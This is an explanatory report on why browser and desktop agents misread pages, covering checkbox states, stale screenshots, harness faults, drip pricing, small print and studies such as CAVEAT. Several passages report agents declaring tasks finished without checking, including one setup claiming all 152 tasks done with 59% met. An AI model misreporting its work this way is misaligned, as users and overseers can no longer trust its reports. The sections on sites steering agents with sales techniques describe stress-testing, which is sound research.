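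No published test seems to isolate minus signs, decimal points or currency marks in screenshots. The closest result comes from *LinguDistill* (2026), which describes a training method that strengthens the language ability of a small vision-language model. The paper examines 172 questions that a comparison model answered correctly and the LinguDistill model got wrong. In some, the LinguDistill model shortened numbers, turning 5.04 into 5 and 25.9 into 25.

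The LinguDistill model also failed on 11 of 50 items of nonsense text, against 4 for the comparison model, and in one case turned "PEAEC" into "peace". The paper attributes these errors to stronger expectations about language. According to the paper, the model shortened numbers because it had learned to rephrase from the model that trained it, even though it was looking in the right place. These examples came from a review of failures, so they don't show how often the model drops the decimal part.

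Some 2026 models did well, but the tests used ordinary text. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever rewrote altered words in Lee and colleagues' test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy in Liu and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI's models did worse in both, although GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller model, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. Lee and colleagues also removed special characters before comparing each transcript with the original, so their scoring may have missed errors such as a dropped minus sign.

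A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could generate pairs of checkout pages that differ only in one mark, such as a minus sign or decimal point, and shrink both by known amounts. An increase in errors at smaller sizes would point to lost detail. If models often dropped unusual signs but rarely added them to ordinary prices, a bias toward typical prices would be a likelier cause. Asking for both the exact characters and the amount due would separate recognition errors from interpretation errors. Supplying the same page as text would show how often a model gets the amount wrong even without having to read an image.

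## Why do agents misjudge what state a page is in?

An agent can read all the text on a page correctly and still misjudge the page's state. It may think that a ticked box is empty, that a date is set when the calendar still needs confirmation, or that a site has saved a form when it hasn't. A person who clicks a checkbox sees the tick appear, but a browser agent gets a still picture of part of the page, taken some time after the click, and has to infer what the picture doesn't show.

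### Ticked boxes and switches

A control that is on often differs from one that is off by only a few pixels, such as a tick, a filled circle, a knob at one end of a slot or a slightly darker shade. Shrinking the screenshot can make the difference even harder to see.

Some controls are ambiguous at any size. If a page has two buttons marked "Monthly" and "Yearly", one dark and one light, a newcomer may not know which shade means "selected". A button that reads "Notifications off" could mean that notifications are already off or that clicking it will turn them off.

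The largest test of this kind used phone screens. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) took 40,918 switches, checkboxes and toggle buttons from public screenshot collections and paired each with two instructions. One called for a change, so the right response was to tap the control. The other called for the state the control was already in, so the right response was to stop and report the task complete. They used about a tenth of the resulting examples as the test.

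GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%. When a tap was needed, they nearly always chose to tap but hit the control only about 20% of the time, so much of the low score comes from tapping in the wrong place. In the other half of the test, the control was already correct and the models only had to leave it alone. These examples are more informative because they don't require accurate tapping. An overall score below 40% means the models got fewer than about 60% of them right.

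All nine models in the study showed this bias toward tapping. The bias would do no harm on the desk lamp's checkout page, where the box for the protection plan starts out checked and needs a click to clear it. But if the box started out empty, the same click would add $10 to the bill.

The best score was 66.4%, from Qwen-2-VL-72B. That score may be inflated, because Qwen-2-VL-72B was one of the two models that Wu and colleagues used to label the controls as on or off. The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and found that 91% gave the right state, so even a perfect agent would appear to fail some of the test.

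Telling the open models to pay attention to the control's state made little difference overall, but training worked better. Wu and colleagues taught four agents to identify the current and desired states and tap only if they differed, which improved accuracy by more than 30%. The training may have improved how accurately the agents perceived the screen and placed their taps, as well as how they reasoned, so the gain doesn't show which had been the main weakness.

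### Dates, sizes and other selections

A choice can be visible on the screen before it has taken effect. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks built around 97 kinds of page component, such as date pickers, sliders and menus. One task shows three similar tables and asks the agent to filter the invoices to late payments in euros. An agent that picks "Late" and "EUR" in the right table still fails unless it clicks that table's "Apply" button. The chosen values may look much the same in their menus before and after that click.

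People needed a median of two steps for these tasks and finished in about five seconds on average. GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% of them using only screenshots and screen positions. GPT-5 mini passed 48.9% that way, but 83.1% when it also received the accessibility tree and could name the element to act on. Both GPT-5 mini results are for the same tasks, so the difference came from what the model could see and how it pointed to things.

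Many calendars outline today's date and put a coloured circle around the selected one, and an agent can confuse the two. When a hotel site already has arrival and departure dates filled in, clicking a day may change either one, depending on the site.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) includes a mock rail site that can present the same date task in different ways. In one version the agent clicks a day in a pop-up calendar. In another it must enter "4 October 2026" as numbers in a plain date field. If it types 04/10/2026 into a field that puts the month first, the field will hold 10 April. The benchmark's published scores don't separate the versions, so they can't show how much the calendar's design matters.

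A page can make its state much easier to read by putting it in words. *ClawBench* (2026) includes a task on the scheduling site Doodle. In one successful run, the agent entered four dates and times, and the page displayed "4 of 10 times selected". In another run, GPT-5.4 could not find stable controls for the cells of the site's weekly grid. It tried about a dozen improvised scripts, none of which selected a time, and gave up after 47 turns. It still judged the page's state correctly, since it didn't claim to have selected any times.

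Sizes and colours on a shopping page can cause errors that are harder to notice, because the site often marks the chosen option only with a thin outline. Suppose the desk lamp came in two sizes and the agent's click on "Large" missed. The agent might then read the price, delivery date and total correctly, but all of them would be for the small lamp.

### One moment and one part of the page

A harness can mislead a model by giving it an old or incomplete view of the page. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for such faults in 40 open-source agents for browsers, desktops and phones. They confirmed 99 faults from about 2,000 problem reports by users and developers. They then searched the other agents for the same mistakes and reproduced those they found, bringing the total to 335.

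SeeAct, a web agent built on GPT-4V, needed a table column called "topics" that it could reach only by scrolling the table sideways. It missed the column, and this coverage error led it to conclude repeatedly, and wrongly, that nothing on the page matched. It then stopped. Such columns are easy to miss because a table can scroll separately from the page. An agent can scroll to the bottom of the page without moving the table, and some systems hide the scroll bar until the user starts scrolling.

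Scrolling can also make an agent miss part of a page. In autoMate, another of the programs that Shao and colleagues studied, the harness scrolled 500 pixels when the agent requested 200. If the window is less than 500 pixels tall, a strip of the page never appears in any screenshot, though the agent could reasonably conclude that it has seen the whole page.

Other content doesn't appear until the agent does something. A form may show its list of cities only after the user picks a province, and its list of districts only after the user picks a city. *CI4A* (2026) compared agents that worked through such menus on the screen with one that could send its choice directly to the page component. The screen-based agents took 4.2 steps on average and were right 74% of the time. The agent with direct access took 1.1 steps and was always right.

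Timing causes a different kind of error. Shao and colleagues found that a program called cua reported a key press as successful before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot showed the screen from before the key press. An agent that sees no change may reasonably repeat its action, but a second click on a checkbox undoes the first. If the agent then gets a late screenshot showing the page between the two clicks, it will believe the box is in the state it wanted when it is actually in the opposite state. Shao and colleagues found timing mismatches in eight of the 40 programs.

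Dialogs, the small windows that open over a page and require a response, can mislead an agent that relies on text. Some of the programs kept describing the page underneath while a dialog blocked it, so the model received a list of the page's buttons but couldn't click them.

In one program, taking a screenshot closed the dropdown menu that the agent had just opened. Each screenshot accurately showed a closed menu, so the agent opened it again and repeated the cycle indefinitely.

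### Remembering the action instead of checking the result

After an agent clicks "Save", the model's input includes its plan to save the file and a record of the click. The natural next sentence would say that the file was saved, even if the save failed. A model that has learned to write plausible continuations needs some reason to look for evidence that the save worked.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Audacity, a sound-editing program. The agent had to add three labels to a recording and export them as a text file. It created the correct labels at the right times, went through an export dialog, and declared the task done. But the file didn't exist, and the agent had never checked whether the export worked.

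The example comes from a comparison between agents that operate programs through the screen and agents that use typed commands. Both kinds attempted the same 440 desktop tasks, and a program checked the final results. The best screen-based agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%. The best command-based agent, using GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, or 69.3% after the researchers added commands it lacked. They used the test's own checking rules to identify the missing commands, so 69.3% is an upper limit rather than a fair score.

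Zhou and colleagues report that the screen-based agents repeatedly declared success without checking. They don't give a percentage for this fault because, when they sorted 80 failed runs, they assigned each run one main cause and counted a missing check under whatever other failure accompanied it.

To test whether agents failed because they didn't know the steps, the researchers also rewrote 176 tasks to spell out the menus, confirmations and save commands. The agents worked about 20% faster, but their success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. Evidently, agents can know that a task includes a save command and still fail to save the file.

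Agents that use typed commands can also misjudge an application's state. One such agent had to change Audacity's default recording format. It mistook a plausible-looking setting for the right one and left the setting that controlled the format unchanged. Commands can make the result easier to inspect, but the agent still has to identify what to inspect.

Emelyanov and colleagues measured how far agents overstate their success on websites. Their six mock sites, which cover shopping, travel and similar errands, record each meaningful action, such as putting an item in the basket or choosing a fare. The researchers compared this record with the agent's statement that it had finished. One combination of model and harness reported finishing all 152 tasks but had met the conditions for only 59% of them, a gap of 41 percentage points. This was the largest gap in the study, and the gap varied widely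 with the harness. It also includes errors other than misjudging the state of a page, such as when an agent misunderstands the request, books the wrong fare and then reports that it has finished.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 300 long tasks across computers, phones and the web, using only screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average of the nine models, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The web was one of the easier settings, where GPT-6 Astra completed 87.5% of tasks and people completed 76.9%.

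Shen and colleagues list the kinds of failure they saw but don't say how often each occurred. The table shows the kinds related to misreading, with their nearest equivalents in this report's scheme.

| Label in *OS-Omni* | Typical symptom | Nearest kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Picks a neighbouring button or an outdated menu item | A bad click, which becomes a state error if the agent doesn't notice |
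| Semantic interpretation | Misreads text, labels or the state of something on the page | Recognition, interpretation or state error |
| Long-horizon state tracking | Forgets a copied value or repeats a step it has already completed | State error |
| Persistence | Makes a visible change but doesn't save, send or confirm it | State error or checking failure |
| Timing or modal handling | Acts before loading finishes, or types into a dialog by mistake | Coverage or state error |

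Two cases show the harm such errors could cause. On a mock banking site, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. On a mock travel site, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user had requested was missing, so checking only the number of bookings would not have revealed the mistake.

The agents' limited history may have contributed to the duplicates. At each step, they received the current screenshot and only the three most recent steps with their screenshots, although a task could run for 300 steps or more. An agent that submitted a transfer ten steps earlier would have had no record of it unless it appeared on the current page or in the agent's recent notes. Shen and colleagues don't establish whether this caused the duplicates. A longer record would help an agent remember that it had clicked "Transfer", but only the bank's list of transactions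 could show whether the money had moved.

An agent can also fail to realise that it has finished. In *EntWorld*, Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,756 questions about records in six business programs. In one case, in a customer-records program, the agent understood the question and could have answered it from the page it had reached after its fifth step, but it misjudged the page and carried on. After its last step it overlooked the information again and gave a wrong answer.

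In this case the agent had the evidence but didn't use it, so scrolling further or waiting longer would not have helped. Mo and colleagues also found that extra evidence helps only a model that can use it. Adding screenshots to the accessibility tree lowered the average success rate of an untrained Qwen model from 27.2% to 22.3%. The same addition raised the rate from 35.2% to 53.7% for a version of the model trained on business software. The models in this study are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

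### Faults of the model and faults of the software

An agent may misjudge a page because its harness gives it false information. Shao and colleagues found several programs that reported changes that had not happened. In one, a browser tool reported flipping a switch that hadn't moved. Another reported saving a file it hadn't written. In Skyvern, a web agent, part of the software marked an action as completed as soon as it had sent the instruction, without looking at the page again. A model that trusts such a report can wrongly believe that the action succeeded.

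The harness can also send a correctly aimed click to the wrong place. UI-TARS-desktop, an agent for desktop computers, kept a small transparent status window on top of the screen. When a user asked it to send a WhatsApp message, it typed the message correctly and chose the right position for the "Send" button, but the click landed on the status window and the message was never sent. In *CI4A*'s tests, a small discrepancy in a display setting shifted every screen position, so no click on a date had any effect for one whole run.

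Even a click in the right place can have no effect. A normal click sets off a series of events in the browser as the pointer moves, reaches the button, presses down and lets go. Amazon AGI Lab first used a simple command that triggered only the click event. This often worked, but some sites didn't respond because their code relied on the whole series. The lab rebuilt the series by hand and later switched to Playwright, an established program for controlling browsers.

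To tell the two kinds of fault apart, an investigator needs the exact input the model received and an independent record of the page at that moment. The table applies this to the ticked protection plan in the desk lamp example. In each case the agent says it has removed the plan, but the plan is still in the order.

| What the records show | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The model received a current, legible screenshot with the box ticked | The model misread the box or didn't look |
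| The model received an old screenshot, from before the page had ticked the box | The harness |
| The model chose the centre of the box, but the click landed elsewhere | The harness |
| The model chose a point beside the box, and the click landed there | The model's aim, followed by a failure to check |
| The harness reported that the box was clear, but the next screenshot showed a tick | Both: the report was false, and the model ignored evidence against it |

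These software faults often go unnoticed. Of the 335 failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed, 119 produced wrong behaviour without a crash or error message. In 26.3% of all 335 failures, the agent received missing, outdated or wrong information about the screen. In another 18.2%, the software reported a status that no longer matched the screen, or lost track of something such as a closed window. In the remaining 55.5%, the software allowed steps it should have blocked or flagged, such as repeating an action that was changing nothing.

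These percentages don't show how often software is to blame when an agent fails, because Shao and colleagues collected only software faults. Their largest group also depends on a judgement about whether the software or the model should have caught the problem. In one of their examples, an agent called Surf typed commands before it had opened the terminal window meant to receive them. The researchers count this as a fault in the software, which could have confirmed that the window was open, but a more careful model could also have seen from the screenshot that it wasn't.

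## Why do agents miss fees and terms that appear late, small or nowhere?

An agent can read every figure on a page and judge the page's state correctly, and still report too low a cost. Take the $5 handling fee on the desk lamp. The shop might add it on the last page before payment, after the agent has chosen the lamp, so the agent has to go back and compare its options again. It might mention the fee on the lamp's page in small grey type under the delivery times, where the agent has to find it and work out how it changes the bill. Or it might not state the fee anywhere until the buyer enters an address, so the agent can't read it before then.

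### Costs that appear later in the purchase

Drip pricing works because people usually compare prices before they reach the checkout. Suppose one shop lists a lamp at $80 and adds $12 in required fees at checkout, while another lists the same lamp at $88 and adds nothing. In the search results the first offer looks $8 cheaper, but it costs $92, which is $4 more than the second. An agent with a $95 limit would see the $92 total, confirm that it was under the limit, and order. It would have read every figure correctly but chosen between the offers before it knew both totals.

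Sellers have a reason to show fees late. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed a large experiment on StubHub, a ticket site. When the site showed its fees upfront, people bought fewer tickets and chose lower-quality ones. Showing fees late made prices hard to compare and led people to spend more.

An agent could in principle open every offer and compare the final prices. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents actually do in nine simulated marketplaces. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University modelled these on real sites that sell goods and services such as groceries, sneakers, holiday lodging and freelance work. They gave agents requests that combined firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as the lowest price or the longest battery life. Exactly one product in each catalogue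 met every requirement and was best on every preference, so each task had one correct purchase.

The agents attempted each task on two versions of the site, one without steering and one with it. The steered version used eight common sales techniques to favour a random set of products that never included the right one. It contained no false statements and showed every cost before the purchase. The request, the products and their true prices were the same in both versions.

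Five models from different developers attempted 52 tasks three times on each version. They bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without steering and 17.3% with it. Most of the wrong purchases were products the site was promoting. The agents bought one of the six most heavily promoted products in 62.8% of steered attempts, compared with 1.3% when the site didn't promote them.

Only part of that fall relates to prices. Li and colleagues also switched on one technique at a time on their general shopping site, using GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the five models, at low reasoning effort.

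| Technique switched on | What the site does | Best purchases in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Presents products neutrally | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Puts paid listings near the top | 38 |
| Preferential ranking | Sorts favoured products first | 45 |
| Drip pricing | Shows part of the cost later | 50 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 54 |
| Promotional framing | Adds discounts and old prices | 56 |
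| Friction | Makes some choices take more steps | 57 |
| Trust signals | Displays badges and ratings prominently | 58 |
| Scarcity and popularity cues | Warns of low stock or high demand | 59 |
| All eight | All of the above | 31 |

The two most harmful techniques change which products the agent sees first, and drip pricing ranks third. Used alone, friction, trust signals and scarcity cues each lowered the score by only one to three purchases, a drop that could be due to chance.

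In this test, the search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version that met the request appeared only on the product's own page. For example, a laptop might be listed at $700 when the model with enough memory cost $850. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model than Sol, made 35 poor purchases in 60 attempts with drip pricing alone, and all 35 were of the drip-priced product. Ordinary mistakes would have been spread over the roughly 70 products in each catalogue, so the late price is the likely cause.

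The purchase alone doesn't show which error the agent made. It may never have opened the product page, which is a coverage error, or it may have opened the page, seen the higher price and gone on using the lower one, which is a failure to check.

Li and colleagues did find 23 clear failures in which the agent found the best product but rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged an important fact. Most often, it had confused the list price with the payable price. The 23 failures came from 19 combinations of model, task and site version. In 13 of those combinations, the same model got the fact right on another attempt and bought the best product, which suggests that the models could often handle these facts, but not reliably.

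Twenty-three is few compared with the roughly 810 failed attempts in the main comparison, but an agent can make this mistake only if it first finds the best product, and many never did. Li and colleagues tested this by moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened the page in all 60 attempts and bought the product in 48. On a harder version of the site, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it. All 50 failures ended on the first page of results.

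Each agent could take up to 250 steps and none reached that limit, so the limit did not cause them to stop early. Stopping early makes fees that appear late more harmful, because an agent that opens only one product page has no other full price to compare it with.

Agents also added priorities that users had not stated. When a request gave two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the product that best met the first one, out of those it had inspected. It did so in 45 of 50 attempts with the preferences in one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed. A buyer who asks for a light, cheap laptop may therefore get one that is light but not especially cheap, even if the agent reads every price correctly.

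*CAVEAT* is a stress test, so its 17.3% is not an estimate of how agents perform on real shopping sites. Its marketplaces used all eight techniques at once and always against the right purchase, whereas a real site will sometimes promote a product that suits the buyer. But *CAVEAT* left out fake reviews, invented former prices and other deceptions that some real sites use. On the general shopping site with all eight techniques, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 51.7% at low reasoning effort to 90.0% at high effort, and a harness that added a check before purchase improved the results of other configurations.

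An agent might not open another page because the extra steps take time and money. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop and had to request each detail, such as price or package weight, separately. Given a vague instruction, they chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when the details were free, but in 29% when each request carried a pretend cost of $10. The models often didn't request the weight, which they needed to work out the unit price.

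Ten dollars is far more than it costs to open a web page, so the 29% result is weak evidence about real shopping. The results are more useful for a more specific instruction, which clearly asked for the lowest price per weight. With that instruction, the models chose correctly in 94% of sessions with free details and 83% with the $10 cost. Knowing which figure mattered seems to have kept them looking for it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

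### Terms in small print

A term in small print is already on the page, so the agent can find it without going further into the purchase. But the term may change the cost long after the purchase, when neither the agent nor the buyer is checking. Introductory rates are a common example.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheaper of two internet plans. Plan A's page shows "$35 a month" in large type. In small print, the page lists an increase to $65 after six months and a mandatory router rental of $8 a month. Plan B costs $55 a month with a router included, and its price doesn't change.

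Over T months, where T is more than six, plan A costs:

(6 × $35) + ((T − 6) × $65) + (T × $8)

The table shows what the agent would report for two years if it took in different amounts of the small print.

| What the agent takes into account | First month | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, large type only | $35 | $840 |
| Plan A, with router rental | $43 | $1,032 |
| Plan A, with router rental and later price | $43 | $1,572 |
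| Plan B | $55 | $1,320 |

Plan A costs $12 less in the first month but $252 more over two years. An agent that notices the router but misses the price rise will still choose the wrong plan for a two-year stay. The first bill will be exactly $43, so the agent's answer will look correct until the seventh bill.

The right choice also depends on how long the customer will stay. The two plans cost the same, $550, after ten months. Plan A is cheaper for a student who needs internet for an eight-month academic year, while plan B is cheaper for someone who expects to stay for two years. The agent can't tell which plan is cheapest until it knows the period, which the user may not have given. An agent that compares the first month's prices because they are the most prominent is choosing a period for the user without saying so.

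Several of the errors described earlier can hide the price rise. The agent may miss terms inside a section it has to click to expand, which would be a coverage error. Terms in pale grey type may become illegible when the harness shrinks the screenshot. Plan A's price might also have a small raised "1" after it, pointing to a footnote. If the model reads that mark as a digit, it will get $351, which is implausible enough to notice. If it drops the mark, it loses the only sign near the price that conditions apply.

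The wording can also be a problem. "$35 for 6 months" might mean $35 each month or $35 for the whole period. An agent that reads "Standard rates apply thereafter" knows the price will change but has to find the new price on another page. A customer tied to the plan by a two-year contract may also have to pay a fee to leave after the cheap period ends.

Some terms require the customer to do something, so reading them is only part of the job. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, built a simulated car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers. The twenty-clause rental contract included a preselected extra, costing up to $12, that the renter could cancel online before a deadline stated deep in the contract.

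Without an assistant, the model acting as a renter opened at least one seller's terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts days and the other counts rentals, and the terms it opened may have belonged to another seller. When an assistant gave the same model a concrete plan by summarising the terms and setting reminders, timely cancellations rose to 93%, even though the renter still had to cancel the extra itself. They rose to 97% when the assistant could also cancel it.

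These renters chose from menus of possible actions rather than operating a browser, and they had errands to run as well as a car to rent. Huang and Xiao also warn that their results describe a market of unusually keen readers, not of typical human customers. Still, the experiment separates opening the terms from using them, and a log that shows an agent opened the terms doesn't establish that it used them.

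An agent should at least open the terms before committing its user to something. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, fails an agent that signs a lease or an employment agreement without reviewing the terms or warning the user about them. Long agreements are harder to review. Some exceed the 50,000 characters that Anthropic's page-reading tool returns at once, so an agent may have to read them in pieces and remember a deadline from one piece while reading the next.

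Agents can also give irrelevant small print too much weight. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to agents' tendency to treat all the text on a page as about equally important.

### Costs the site does not state before checkout

Sometimes an agent reads everything on the site before checkout and still can't tell what the purchase will cost. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing merchants instead of agents. They wrote a "mandate", a buyer's instructions with specific conditions, and checked whether each merchant's own pages showed if those conditions were met.

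A total is decidable, in their sense, if the pages give the price, the currency, what the price covers and all the mandatory charges for the chosen item, or at least a limit on those charges. A total that the pages clearly show to be over budget is still decidable, because the agent can decide against the purchase.

The reasoning can be written as a simple test. Let B be the buyer's budget, K the charges that the agent knows about, and U the charges that it doesn't know. The agent can:

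- accept the price if the largest possible value of U is no more than B − K;
- reject it if K is already more than B;
- do neither otherwise.

For the desk lamp without the protection plan, B is $95. If the agent knows the $80 price and the $5 delivery charge, K is $85, which leaves $10 for anything else. The agent can tell that taxes and fees will fit within that $10 if the page shows "no more than $8 in taxes and fees", but not if it shows only "Taxes and fees calculated at checkout".

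The researchers applied this idea to 330 online stores, nearly all of them retailers, in October 2026. The mandate was for one item delivered to a New York ZIP code, with a budget 25% above the displayed price. A program with fixed rules examined each store's home page, one product page, and the policy pages linked from those two pages.

| Did the pages settle the total? | Stores |
|---|---|
| Yes | 18 |
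| No, because of tax | 137 |
| No, because of shipping | 41 |
| Unknown | 134 |

In the unknown cases, the program couldn't find or read a page it needed, or its rules gave no clear result. Even if all 134 of those stores stated enough to determine the total, fewer than half of the 330 stores would have.

But the program was probably too strict. An AI model rechecked a sample of 192 of its verdicts on costs, delivery and returns, and agreed with only 57% of the failures. The sample covered more than totals and wasn't designed to be representative, so it can't be used to correct the 178 failures in the table. But the recheck suggests that some of those stores had stated terms that the program misread.

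The rules also didn't account for an agent's general knowledge. Sales tax in New York City is a little under 9%, so an agent that knew the rate and the shipping charge could often confirm that an order would stay within a budget 25% above the displayed price. Such an agent could handle some of the 137 stores that failed because of tax. A tighter budget would leave less room for an estimate, and an agent might not know whether the item was taxable.

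Most importantly, the program never opened a cart or checkout. Many of the stores may give an exact total as soon as the buyer enters an address. The study therefore measures what an agent can find out before checkout, and its figures don't mean that 178 stores hide their charges until after payment. The stores also weren't a random sample, since most came from lists supplied by a company that runs a shopping agent.

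De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also examined four large merchants in more detail, each with its own mandate of seven conditions. None of the four mandates could be confirmed as met.

| Merchant | What the pages settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A total within the budget | Whether the buyer would get the whole fare back after cancelling within 24 hours |
| Resort | The cancellation rule | Tax on the nightly rate, and so the total |
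| Subscription with equipment | The recurring price | The price of the equipment, shipping and tax |
| Hotel | Five of the seven conditions | Whether a mandatory nightly fee applied on the chosen dates, and the cancellation terms |

One of the airline's two relevant policy pages offered cancellation without penalty, while the other listed part of the fare as non-refundable. At the hotel, a statement about the nightly fee appeared for the site's default dates but disappeared when the researchers chose others. An agent that had read the first version could not have told whether the fee no longer applied or was just no longer shown.

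An agent doesn't always need the total to reject an offer. The buyer required free cancellation up to the day before arrival. The resort's cancellation rule was clear and didn't allow that, so the agent could turn the offer down for that reason alone.

These four cases are weak evidence about merchants in general. The researchers observed each merchant once, and a single AI assistant judged all the results using rules it had helped write. The researchers acknowledge that another rater might reasonably have decided the airline case differently. They also work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. But the gaps are easy to understand, and a person reading the same pages would face them too.

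An agent can't fill these gaps by reading the page more accurately, because the page doesn't contain the missing figure. For example, the page may say only "tax calculated at checkout." In some cases the shop doesn't calculate the figure until it has an address. The agent can enter the address, ask the seller, or estimate a limit from what it knows about tax and shipping. If none of these is possible, it can tell the user that the total is unknown.

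An agent that goes further into the checkout may give the shop personal details before the user has decided to buy, and putting a ticket or hotel room in a cart can take it off sale for other customers. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues kept their tests out of carts partly for this reason. A user may reasonably want an agent to compare ten hotels without starting a booking at each one.

The agent makes its own error when it treats an unknown charge as zero. If the page doesn't specify tax and fees and the agent reports $85 as the lamp's full cost, it has read the page correctly but claimed more than the page supports. "$85 plus tax and any fees" would be accurate, though less convenient.

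Chatbots often quote a price when a company's website doesn't show one. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* describes a test on 136 company websites that displayed no price. With web search switched on, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each company charged. A price appeared in 78.5% of the answers. Some of these prices may have been right, since about a third of the answers didn't cite the company's own site and could have drawn on reviews or price comparisons. The researchers also checked 38 cases where the assistants seemed to disagree. Ten involved a wrong price for the right company, and 17 came from comparing different plans or billing periods.

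That study comes from BeSeenByAI, which sells services to companies that want AI systems to cite them. It tested chatbots, not browser agents. A browser agent that stays on the seller's site has fewer places to pick up a wrong price, but it can still use one from its training data or an earlier search.

Laws on price disclosure can reduce the number of charges that appear late or not at all. In Britain, rules that took effect in April 2025 require businesses to show the total price upfront, including unavoidable fees. In the first major case under these rules, described in Resolver's *Drip pricing explained*, the Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator, found that AA Driving School and BSM Driving School had shown more than 80,000 customers prices without a mandatory £3 booking fee. The fee appeared later in the booking, and the companies had to pay £4.2 million.

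Such rules may not cover every cost that appears late. In *CAVEAT*'s drip-pricing test, the search results showed a true price, but for a different version of the product than the one the buyer needed. A shop could argue that it had left out no mandatory fee, and agents would still have to open the product page to find the price of the right version.

Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers to advertise total prices, but only for short-term lodging and live-event tickets. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the total may leave out government charges and shipping if the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay. A hotel can therefore follow the rule and still advertise a "total" that excludes tax, which can leave an agent unable to tell whether a room fits the budget.

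## How are misreadings measured, and how common are they?

No published study seems to report how often browser agents misread pages overall. Researchers have measured related things by sorting failed runs by cause, changing one feature of a page to see whether the agent acts differently, or planting misleading designs and counting how often agents accept them. These methods measure different things, so their percentages can't be averaged into one error rate.

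### Sorting failed runs by cause

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini into four categories. The agent worked from screenshots and could take up to 50 steps per task. The table gives the results for 316 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work.

| Category | What it covers | Share on OSWorld | Nearest kind of error |
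|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | Misunderstanding the task, extracting the wrong information, or assuming that a failed action worked | 82.6% | Interpretation error, state error or checking failure |
| Visual state misunderstanding | Holding a false belief about the visible screen, such as which item is selected | 73.1% | Recognition or state error |
| Hidden operation blindness | Not finding a command inside a menu or behind a keyboard shortcut | 67.1% | None, since the agent may have read the screen correctly |
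| Grounding error | Choosing the right target but missing it | 27.5% | State error, if the agent doesn't notice |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one run can have several labels. An AI judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assigned the labels after inspecting the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each run. The paper doesn't report that people checked the labels.

Visual state misunderstanding is the label closest to misreading. The judge applied it if the problem occurred anywhere in a run, so the 73.1% figure could be high even if agents misunderstood the screen on few steps. An agent with a 3% chance of misunderstanding the screen at each step, independent of the other steps, would do so at least once in 78% of 50-step runs.

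AgentNetBench shows the agent a recorded screenshot and compares its next action with the recorded one. The judge labelled single steps on this benchmark instead of whole tasks, and visual state misunderstanding was the most prominent problem, at 45.1%. It also occurred on WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks, but there the researchers single out grounding errors, at 70.0%, which they attribute to crowded pages with small targets. The WebForge results come from an agent that completed only one of the 50 tasks.

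The denominator of the OSWorld percentages is also unclear. The judge's instructions call for dividing by all runs, including successful ones. The agent's success rate was 18.3%, which would leave at most 81.7% of runs as failures, slightly less than the 82.6% labelled as cognitive failures. Partial credit could explain the difference, because the instructions count a partly completed task as a failure. Alternatively, the researchers may have divided by failed runs only.

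Even if every label were right, the categories would be a poor measure of how often agents misread prices. The judge's instructions list "wrong extraction" under cognitive failure, so that category could include both an agent that copied $10 from a page showing $100 and an agent that believed a missed click had worked.

A label also doesn't show that the run would have succeeded without the labelled problem. Choi and colleagues gave the agent cropped images from earlier successful runs and a detector that blocked its next action when the agent seemed to have gone wrong. Visual state misunderstanding fell from 73.1% to 32.3%, but the success rate rose only from 18.3% to 27.2%, so many runs evidently had other problems too. When they supplied full screenshots from earlier runs instead of crops, visual state misunderstanding fell only slightly, to 69.6%, and grounding errors rose to 36.1%.

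### Changing one feature of the page

A paired test gives better evidence of what causes a misreading. The agent attempts the same task on two versions of a page that differ in one respect, and researchers compare what it does on each.

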